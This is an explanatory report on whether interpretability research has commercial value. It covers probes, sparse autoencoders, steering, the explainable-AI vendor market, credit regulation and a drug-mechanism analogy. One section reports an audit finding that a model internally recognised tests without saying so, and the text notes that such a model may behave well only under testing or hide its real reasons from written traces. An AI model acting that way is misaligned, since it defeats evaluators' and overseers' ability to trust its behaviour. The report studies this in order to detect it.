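# Commercial applications of interpretability research

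## What interpretability produces and who might pay for it

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers run the network on many examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. This gives them a working program but no list of the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of those rules. Companies now try to sell the findings or use them to build their own models. The uses range from filtering harmful messages to searching for new signs of disease.

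Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A developer trains the model to predict the next piece of a text and then, in post-training, shapes how it answers and acts. Anyone can test the finished model by prompting it and reading the replies. Interpretability has to offer customers something that this testing does not.

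### What researchers do with activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 5,120 numbers and there are 64 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 640 lists. These lists hold a lot of information about the text, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them.

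The cheapest thing to do with an activation is to read one fact off it. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose a company wants to flag messages about self-harm. It collects messages that people have already sorted, runs them through the model, and stores the activation $h$ for each. It then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

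comes out near 1 for the messages to flag and near 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes $h$ anyway in the course of answering, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. But someone has to know in advance what to look for, and has to find labelled examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, a feature being a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI used. Leaving out a constant offset, it is

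$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z.$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, which leaves $z$, a long list of mostly zeros. The decoder $W_{dec}$ holds one direction per feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small. This objective doesn't measure whether the features make sense to people. Many of them do, but this is an empirical finding that researchers have to check again for every feature dictionary (the full set of features that one autoencoder has learned).

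Take the words "Whenever I find myself growing grim", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up what happens at "growing" in an early dictionary that Anthropic made for a very small, one-layer model. (That dictionary kept features few by penalising their total strength, where TopK fixes their number.) Out of thousands of features, four are active at a strength worth counting. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, responds to "grow" and its inflections. One at 15% responds to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", one at 12% to the ending "-ing", and one at 8% to verbs about the body. So the reconstruction at this word is, near enough,

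$$\hat{h} = z_{grow}d_{grow} + z_{me}d_{me} + z_{ing}d_{ing} + z_{body}d_{body},$$

where each $d$ is a feature's direction. Grindrod chose the example because it is unusually clean; most words activate more features, some of them hard to make sense of. Even here one label is off. A language model wrote the automatic labels after reading passages that activate each feature, and it described the fourth as covering physical force or effort. The passages themselves are about knees flexing and nostrils flaring.

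Current dictionaries are much bigger. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents one with about 80,000 features per layer for the Alibaba model above, and 50 or 100 of them are active on any token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

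Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The usual method is $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction, such as a feature's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Negative values of $\alpha$ suppress the concept. In one case in *Qwen-Scope*, a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were in the bad answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. In the most famous case, from 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature until Claude would talk about nothing else. Grindrod adds that visible effects usually require a strength the feature would never reach on its own, and that steering often makes the model produce nonsense or repeat itself.

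Attribution estimates how much each internal part of a model contributed to a particular output. (Explainable AI, an older family of tools sold since about 2017, mostly scores the contribution of each *input*.) *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a simple form of attribution. Goodfire calculated how much the score of the model's chosen word would change if each feature became slightly stronger, and offered users the features with the largest effect as candidates for steering. Some of these worked reliably, but others that looked nearly identical did almost nothing. Anthropic's researchers link many such estimates into a graph. For the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", the graph leads from features for capitals and states through one for Texas to the answer, "Austin".

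### Neurons or features

Training a dictionary for every layer of every model is expensive, and researchers now disagree about whether it is necessary. Researchers gave up on studying neurons, the obvious units of a network, each of which outputs one number, because many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs several into each neuron, and a second network has to separate them.

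Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, rejects this account. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples of superposition, now thinks researchers misread them. When a neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately in preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen threshold. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical follow-up from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports firmer numbers for another model, whose prediction error rose by only 2.9% when the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations were switched off. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues too accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

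Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026 suggests how neurons could respond to unrelated inputs and still be interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The two inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

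This shift is real, and research beyond the two companies' November papers contributed to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that tracing an output through neurons takes no more parts than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 dictionaries of a closely related type and found that in the later layers of most models, features that copy a single neuron accounted for a large part of the learned features' activity, often over half.

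The same paper also has the best evidence for keeping dictionaries. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for specific two-word phrases, the learned feature they selected responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. Neurons are also harder to use in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to read through to explain one word, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

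Some researchers would take a middle position or doubt both sides. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the main list of numbers that passes between layers, but not in the neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, disputes the assumption that a direction stands for a concept at all. Hewitt built one steering direction that produces four different behaviours at four strengths. Because Hewitt designed the direction to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary features behave this way, but it is a good reason for buyers to test a steering product at the exact strength they will use.

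The commercial question in this dispute is whether neurons, which come with the model at no extra cost, work well enough. Early evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), in which neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

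### The possible buyers

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the hoped-for uses of interpretability as monitoring and auditing AI systems, controlling them, predicting their behaviour, improving their capabilities and extracting knowledge from them. These uses appeal to quite different customers.

Firms that use a model in their own products want it to be reliable and cheap to supervise. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's Eric Ho, that testing AI from the outside is not enough once it does critical work. This is a seller's argument. There is also a practical obstacle, because a firm that rents a closed model over the internet normally has no access to its activations. Such a firm can only buy what the model's owner offers or move to a model whose weights it can download.

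Developers who train models have full access to them and the most varied needs. The applications in *Qwen-Scope* fairly represent what these developers want: finding tests that duplicate each other, sorting toxic text, generating training data, and stopping a model from switching languages or repeating itself endlessly. Developers can do all of this with their own staff, so they may never pay anyone else for it.

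Regulated lenders have a narrower need, which is to explain each decision well enough to satisfy a regulator. American law requires them to tell applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. Science companies want to find out what a model has learned about the world that people don't yet know. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease, in which researchers found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of illness. Governments want evidence about dangerous models that does not rely on the developer's word. They can pay for it directly or write rules that make others pay.

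### Everyday faults and safety-critical goals

Two findings from one audit show how much these needs can differ. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers examined the model with a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the fault to a batch of training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Any user could see this ordinary fault, and anyone could check afterwards that it was gone.

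The tool also revealed cases in which the model internally represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Reading the outputs would not have shown this, which matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Safety-critical goals are aims of this second kind, such as detecting deception or hidden goals in models too capable for people to check by their outputs. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now treats these goals as urgent because its newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less.

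Success is also much harder to prove here. The researchers could not directly observe whether the model "believed" it was in a test. They could only show that the signal appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and that it weakened when they made the tests more realistic. It is harder to sell to a customer who has to trust this indirect evidence than to one who can see that their chatbot has stopped speaking Russian.

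### Three questions for any application

A buyer would want to know whether an interpretability method beats the baseline, which is the cheapest method that does the same job without looking inside the model. For flagging messages, the baseline might be a keyword list or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to classify or grade text. For steering, it is usually a sentence in the prompt, such as "answer in English". Published comparisons often omit this baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, the simple formula behind the probe above. This result counts against sparse autoencoders, but both methods work on activations, so a buyer can't use it to decide whether to look inside the model at all.

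A sale to an outside customer is the clearest evidence that interpretability has commercial value. A developer's spending on its own interpretability team also counts, since the money could go elsewhere, though it may reflect worry about safety as much as expected profit. Investment shows only that investors expect customers later. Free use is even weaker evidence. Goodfire, for example, had withdrawn its public Llama 3 demonstration and the accompanying programming interface by February 2026.

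Whether a method serves a safety-critical goal does not follow from the answers to the other two questions. A probe that saves money on filtering abuse may be useless against a model that hides its aims. A method that does worse than an LLM judge on ordinary messages could still be worth having where the outputs contain no evidence the judge could use.

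## What buyers paid for in the first market for AI explanations

Companies sold explanations of AI decisions for years before anyone sold access to the inside of a language model. Their customers were mostly banks, insurers and other large firms, whose models typically produced a single number, such as the chance that an applicant would default on a loan. By about 2017, many of these firms wanted to replace simple formulas with more accurate models, often made up of hundreds of decision trees, but no employee could trace how such a model got from input to output. Explainable AI products offered them a reason for each prediction.

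### How the tools divide up a prediction

LIME, a method from 2016, explains a single prediction by imitating the model on similar inputs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) calls this local approximation. For a loan applicant, the software makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. A large positive weight on debt means that, among similar applicants, more debt goes with a higher predicted risk. But the weights also depend on how the software alters the copies and how it measures closeness, and there is no obviously right choice for either.

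Shapley values have a firmer mathematical basis. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a general method called SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one.

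Suppose a model uses only debt and income, and write $v$ for the default risk it predicts when we know some of the inputs:

$$v(\text{nothing}) = 0.10,\quad v(\text{debt}) = 0.30,\quad v(\text{income}) = 0.20,\quad v(\text{both}) = 0.50.$$

The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so there is 0.40 to divide between debt and income. If we learn the debt first, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30, so debt adds 0.20. If we already know the income, learning the debt raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50, so debt adds 0.30. Debt's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. Income adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, as they should.

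The order matters here because the inputs interact. Debt alone would add 0.20 and income alone would add 0.10. The remaining 0.10 comes only from the combination, because a large debt is worse on a low income. Averaging over both orders splits this 0.10 equally between the two inputs.

With $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

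where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $i$. The bracket is what $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only this formula has together. The values add up to the whole difference, inputs that contribute equally get equal credit, an input that never changes $v$ gets none, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values.

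These guarantees depend on $v$, which someone has to define. A model that needs both debt and income can't run on debt alone. The usual solution is to keep this applicant's debt, fill in the incomes of many other applicants one at a time, and average the predictions. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with an enormous mortgage and almost no income. Using only the incomes of people with similar debts avoids these combinations, but it can give credit to an input that the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses. This is a serious defect for a lender who has to tell an applicant the real reasons for a refusal.

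The other difficulty is computing time, since thirty inputs form about a billion groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP's general-purpose version estimates the values with a variant of LIME and assumes that the inputs are independent. A later version uses the structure of decision trees, which made SHAP practical for many of the models that banks and insurers wanted to use.

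For a plain weighted sum of inputs, none of this is necessary. The value assigned to input $i$ is then $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its weight multiplied by the difference between this applicant's figure and the average.

Except for the version for trees, these methods only run the model and examine its outputs. Most of what the first vendors sold was therefore a systematic way of testing a model from the outside, rather than interpretability.

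### Where the demand came from

DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a four-year Explainable AI programme in 2017. It paid research teams to build AI systems whose users could understand them and judge when to trust them. The programme brought money and attention to the subject but created no legal duty.

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. In most cases where such decisions are permitted, the person can also demand human review and contest the outcome. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

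In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles an organisation applied to their data, and that a complicated formula does not count. The court added that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can find this out by running its model again with, for example, a different income, which costs almost nothing.

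The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on complex algorithms, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that a lender could not use its model's opacity as an excuse for failing to give those reasons. The bureau added in a September 2023 circular that lenders may not tick the nearest item on a sample form when no item on it is accurate (CFPB, 2023).

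The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's published reading of the law but left the Act and the regulation in force.

Even at its strictest, the duty to give reasons requires rather little explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the example above, a notice could list only the size of the debt and the level of income. The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons. They may, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points, this is the same calculation as the Shapley formula for a weighted sum. A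 lender that keeps its scorecard can therefore produce its reasons without buying anything. Explanation software becomes useful when the lender moves to a more complex model, and for this purpose it is worth at most the extra profit from that model.

Banks' model-risk rules were broader but less binding. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were to have people independent of a model's developers check its design and assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Explanations can help with the first task by showing a validator whether predicted risk rises with debt, as it should. But the guidance was not a statute, and most of it concerned testing and record-keeping.

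The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models. The new guidance has even less force than the old. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third regulator involved, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes, but it still covers other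 AI models.

### From explanation to monitoring

Vendors had a problem from the beginning because the algorithms were free. Lundberg published SHAP's code for anyone to use. IBM and Microsoft released free explanation toolkits in 2019, and Google and Amazon built similar functions into their cloud services for customers already paying for computing. A start-up could still charge for connecting these methods to a company's models and running them reliably, but could hardly charge much for the explanation itself.

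Fiddler, a Californian company, shows how the sales pitch changed. Fiddler AI (2026) lists a September 2019 announcement of a $10.2 million funding round to "Make AI Explainable in Every Enterprise" and an August 2020 announcement whose headline mentioned monitoring as well as explainability. When the company raised $32 million in June 2021, *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup* (Vanian, 2021) described the product as tools that help engineers monitor machine-learning systems. By January 2026 Fiddler was raising another $30 million, and its press release called it an "observability and security platform" (reprinted in Benhamou Global Ventures, *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Deliver the First Control Plane*, 2026).

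Observability, a term from software engineering, means recording enough about a running system to work out what went wrong. For a loan model, this includes comparing this month's applications with the ones in the training data, to catch distribution shift before it produces bad decisions. The software needs only the model's inputs and outputs for this, not its internals.

Language models pushed the vendors further in the same direction. Shapley values suit a model with a few dozen inputs and one number as its output, whereas a chatbot may take in thousands of tokens and return several paragraphs. What it would mean to give each token a share of the credit for an essay is unclear. Companies also often rent their language models and see only the text. So the vendors began to record traces, which log each prompt, document and action in a task, and to grade the text automatically. An engineer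 can often find a fault by reading the trace. If an agent issued a refund twice, for instance, the trace may show that it misread the payment system's reply.

CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, agreed to buy Fiddler in November 2026. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) gives the price as $400 million, citing a Wall Street Journal report. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in its current financial quarter. Fiddler's product tests agents before launch, traces their decisions, flags invented answers and keeps records for audits. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called it "the flight recorder for every agent". The comparison is fair, since both kinds of record help investigators reconstruct what happened, but an agent's record could look innocent if the agent left its real reason out of its written reasoning.

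Fiddler started out explaining models and now also sells protection that works while an agent runs. Its Centor series of custom models blocks malicious prompts and harmful outputs and, by Fiddler's account, adds less than 80 milliseconds to a request (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Anyone selling a probe for the same task would compete with these text filters.

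Arize, which concentrated on monitoring from its early days, sold for the highest known price. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August 2026 to pay $915 million for it, about $815 million of that in cash (Dynatrace, 2026). Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported on 2 October that the sale had gone through. In its announcement, Dynatrace listed detecting false statements, measuring output quality and debugging among its reasons for the purchase, but did not mention explaining individual predictions.

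TruEra had a stronger background in explanation. Two of its founders, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, had published a method based on Shapley values in 2016, before SHAP appeared. The data company Snowflake announced an agreement to buy TruEra's platform on 22 May 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). The announcement describes the purchase as a way to evaluate, monitor and debug models, and mentions explainability only as an area of expertise among TruEra's staff. In their farewell post, TruEra's founders list monitoring first, then finding the root causes of faults, then explainability. They had already begun to use small language models to monitor applications built on large ones, which is a cheap form of LLM judge.

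Apple bought one of the other two companies, the Seattle monitoring start-up WhyLabs, without announcing it. GeekWire found the founders working at Apple and a notice on the company's website that it was discontinuing operations. WhyLabs now offers its platform as open-source code. The other company, Arthur, was founded in New York in 2018 and was still trading under its own chief executive in September 2026, when AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) described its business as discovering and governing a company's AI agents. Arthur says that in 2025 it expanded its tools for evaluating and governing agents.

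### How people used the explanations

Acquisitions show what acquirers wanted, which may differ from what the acquired companies' customers did with the software. Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, investigated this with two sets of interviews. In the first, Fiddler staff held about twenty conversations with data scientists at technology and financial firms who were not yet using explanations, and asked what they needed. In the second, the researchers asked people at organisations with experience of explainability what kinds of explanation they had used, and for whom. About a third of the second group came from non-profit organisations such as universities and think tanks. Most deployments served the engineers who built the models and used explanations to debug them, while few served the people affected by the models' decisions.

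The study is useful evidence about purpose, but it did not measure what anyone spent or whether debugging with explanations worked better than debugging without them. It also predates the chatbots, and a vendor contributed to the part about needs.

Engineers who did rely on explanations often found conflicts between them. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had met such conflicts in their daily work. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four real datasets. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. When asked to choose between conflicting explanations, many data scientists used rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

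If LIME ranks income first and SHAP ranks debt first, a lender's choice of software could change the reasons in its refusal letter, and neither tool can show which ranking is correct. Researchers at Arthur tried to remove this conflict in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) by training models with an extra penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. A developer could choose how much disagreement to accept. This makes the output less confusing, but both methods can still be wrong when they agree.

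### Compliance, faults and understanding

People often conclude from this history that buyers paid for compliance and for finding faults, and much less for understanding. The claim about faults is well supported. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers used explanations to debug, and the announcements from Snowflake and Dynatrace both focused on debugging and output quality. Buyers have similar worries in 2026. Whiting (2026), in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, lists wrong answers, misuse of data and runaway costs, all of which a company can look for without knowing how the model works.

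The evidence on compliance is more mixed. Four of the eight customers TruEra named were banks or insurers, which fits the idea that regulation drove sales. It also fits the simpler explanation that these firms bought monitoring because they had many models and a lot of money depended on them. Snowflake did cite compliance with AI regulations as one benefit, and Kurtz argued that companies need an answer when "a regulator or your board" asks what an agent did.

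But the two largest prices came in August and November 2026, after the CFPB had withdrawn its circular on algorithms and the bank regulators had softened their guidance and excluded agents from it. If American financial rules had been the main source of value, these companies should have become cheaper. Compliance probably mattered more in the early years, when the typical product explained a credit model, than it does for agents now. Sales figures by purpose would settle this, but the deal announcements don't include any.

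Sales may understate the value of understanding, for two reasons. First, free tools hid some of the demand. A bank that used SHAP's open-source code every day paid no vendor for it. Second, finding a fault usually takes some understanding of the model. If a fraud model started to fail, for example, its Shapley values might show an engineer that it relied heavily on the date format of each transaction, and the engineer could then fix it. TruEra sold this kind of root-cause analysis as part of its monitoring product, so customers who bought the product were paying partly for understanding.

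The main product in the first market was a ranking of a model's inputs, which offered a weak form of understanding. Competing tools often produced contradictory rankings, and the rankings did not describe how the model had combined the inputs. The market's history is a reason to doubt that firms will pay for such rankings on their own. It is weaker evidence about start-ups that study the internals of language models, because their methods might find faults that do not appear in a log of prompts and answers.

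## Whether buyers of medicines pay to know how they work

Companies have long sold medicines without knowing how they work. A trial can show that a drug helps patients without showing why, just as testing can show that a neural network performs well without explaining how. The drug market, which is much older than the market for AI explanations, therefore offers some evidence on whether buyers pay extra for an explanation.

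Patients, doctors and insurers pay for a result, such as lower blood sugar. A drug company has to spend money years before it has any result to sell, and it must choose which of many candidates to test in people. It may pay to understand how the candidates work because that helps it choose.

### What the regulator requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, reviewers approve a drug when the evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the people who will take it. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for finding mechanisms, states that the FDA does not require companies to know a drug's mechanism of action, which is the biological interaction that produces the drug's effect.

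Under the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), a company that doesn't know how its drug achieves the desired effect must say so on the label. Companies should also avoid suggesting without support that a drug's mechanism makes it a better treatment. A company therefore can't use a good explanation as a selling point on the label unless it also has evidence that the mechanism makes a difference to patients.

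Knowing how a drug works can still make approval cheaper. The FDA's page describes two well-designed trials as the general expectation, but in February 2026 two of the agency's most senior officials announced a new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include "mechanistic science" (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The confirmatory evidence can also come from animal studies, related diseases or a second trial, so a company that can't explain how its drug works has other options.

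The practical change may be small. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single pivotal trial.

### Drugs without a known target

Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and researchers still don't fully understand how it works. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) discusses another case, cyclobenzaprine, which its developers first intended as an antidepressant and antipsychotic. Doctors now mostly prescribe it to relax muscles, but none of its known targets (the molecules in the body, usually proteins, that a drug acts on) explained this use.

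The accepted explanation of how the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide works was wrong. A standard database listed histamine and muscarinic receptors as its main targets, but in tests the drug had no substantial effect on any of them. It attached instead to certain adrenaline and dopamine receptors, and the dopamine receptors are an accepted target for treating nausea.

Estimates of the share of drugs with no known target vary widely, mostly because of differences in counting methods. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cite one influential review that put the share at 7% of approved drugs and another that found targets for only about 82%, which leaves about 18%. In their own count, 127 of the 1,382 approved drugs in the DrugBank database had no known primary target. They excluded 49 that were unsuitable for the analysis, such as diagnostic agents, drugs applied to the skin and very large molecules,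 which left 78 drugs, or 5.6% of the total.

Next, they used software to compare each drug's chemical structure with those of molecules known to act on more than 2,500 targets. They also searched the literature, and an update to DrugBank supplied more of the missing targets. This left only 13 drugs, about 1%, without a sensible target. A similar search on 1,431 drugs approved worldwide reduced the number without a target from 352 to 44.

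Most of the knowledge missing from the databases therefore existed elsewhere. But the 1% figure makes drugs look better understood than they are, because the researchers counted a target as sensible if it fitted the illness that the drug treats. Knowing which protein a drug attaches to only begins to explain why the patient improves. At least half of all drugs date from a period when researchers tested substances on whole tissues and could only guess at the target. For many of these drugs, the target became known only after patients had started taking them.

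### What companies gain from knowing

Even recent drug discovery has often started without a target. David Swinney and Jason Anthony's *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011) traced the origins of 75 drugs that were the first of their kind when the FDA approved them between 1999 and 2008. Twenty-eight of these, or 37%, came from phenotypic screening, in which researchers try many substances on cells or animals and keep whatever produces the desired change. Only 17 came from choosing a target first and looking for a molecule that acts on it. Among drugs that followed an existing type, choosing a target first was the more common route, presumably because the first drug had already shown that the target was worth pursuing.

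These counts include only successes. Calculating which approach gives a company better odds would also require knowing how many projects of each kind failed.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, did include the failures. They took drug programmes added to a commercial database since 2000 and grouped them into 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a target and a disease. They then checked whether human genetics linked the gene for that target to the same disease or a very similar one. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. Their main measure, relative success, is

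$$RS = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_{!G} / N_{!G}},$$

where $N_G$ is the number of pairs with genetic support that entered a given phase of testing, $X_G$ is the number of those that went on to succeed, and $!G$ marks the same counts for pairs without support. From the first trials in people to launch, the ratio was 2.6. It rose to 3.7 for evidence from diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, where researchers can be more certain which gene is responsible. The advantage was largest in the second and third phases of trials, in which companies find out whether a drug works.

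The result doesn't prove that a company would do 2.6 times as well by following genetics. Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the programmes had begun, so few companies had used it to choose them. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* also suggests that a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target, which would create some of the correlation. The review cites an earlier study that found a ratio of 1.8 using only evidence from genome-wide scans, which this problem is less likely to affect. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

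A rough calculation shows what this knowledge could be worth. Suppose that 10% of all programmes entering trials succeed, which is close to the real figure, and that 7% have genetic support. If $q$ is the chance of success without support, then

$$0.07 \times 2.6q + 0.93q = 0.10,$$

so $q$ is about 9%, and a programme with support has a chance of about 23%.

Now suppose a company has ten candidates and money to test one. Each would cost the same to test, and an approved drug would bring in $1.5 billion. If the company chooses blindly, its chance of success is 10%. If it checks the genetics first, there is a 52% chance ($1 - 0.93^{10}$) that at least one candidate has support, and it can pick that one. Its overall chance of success becomes

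$$0.516 \times 0.234 + 0.484 \times 0.090 \approx 0.164.$$

The extra 6.4 percentage points are worth about $96 million. With the more cautious ratio of 1.8, the information is worth about $51 million. With the original ratio but only two candidates, it is worth $14 million, because usually neither has genetic support. The value comes from being able to change a decision, so the information is worth nothing if the company has one candidate and will test it whatever the genetics show. The dollar figures are somewhat too high, because a programme that survives longer also costs more to test.

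Companies had been slow to act on this. In Minikel and colleagues' data from December 2022, 4.8% of the pairs then in trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is the delay between the genetic discovery and the first trial, which averaged 13 years in programmes that did start from genetics. Another is that many of the genes may be hard to target with a drug.

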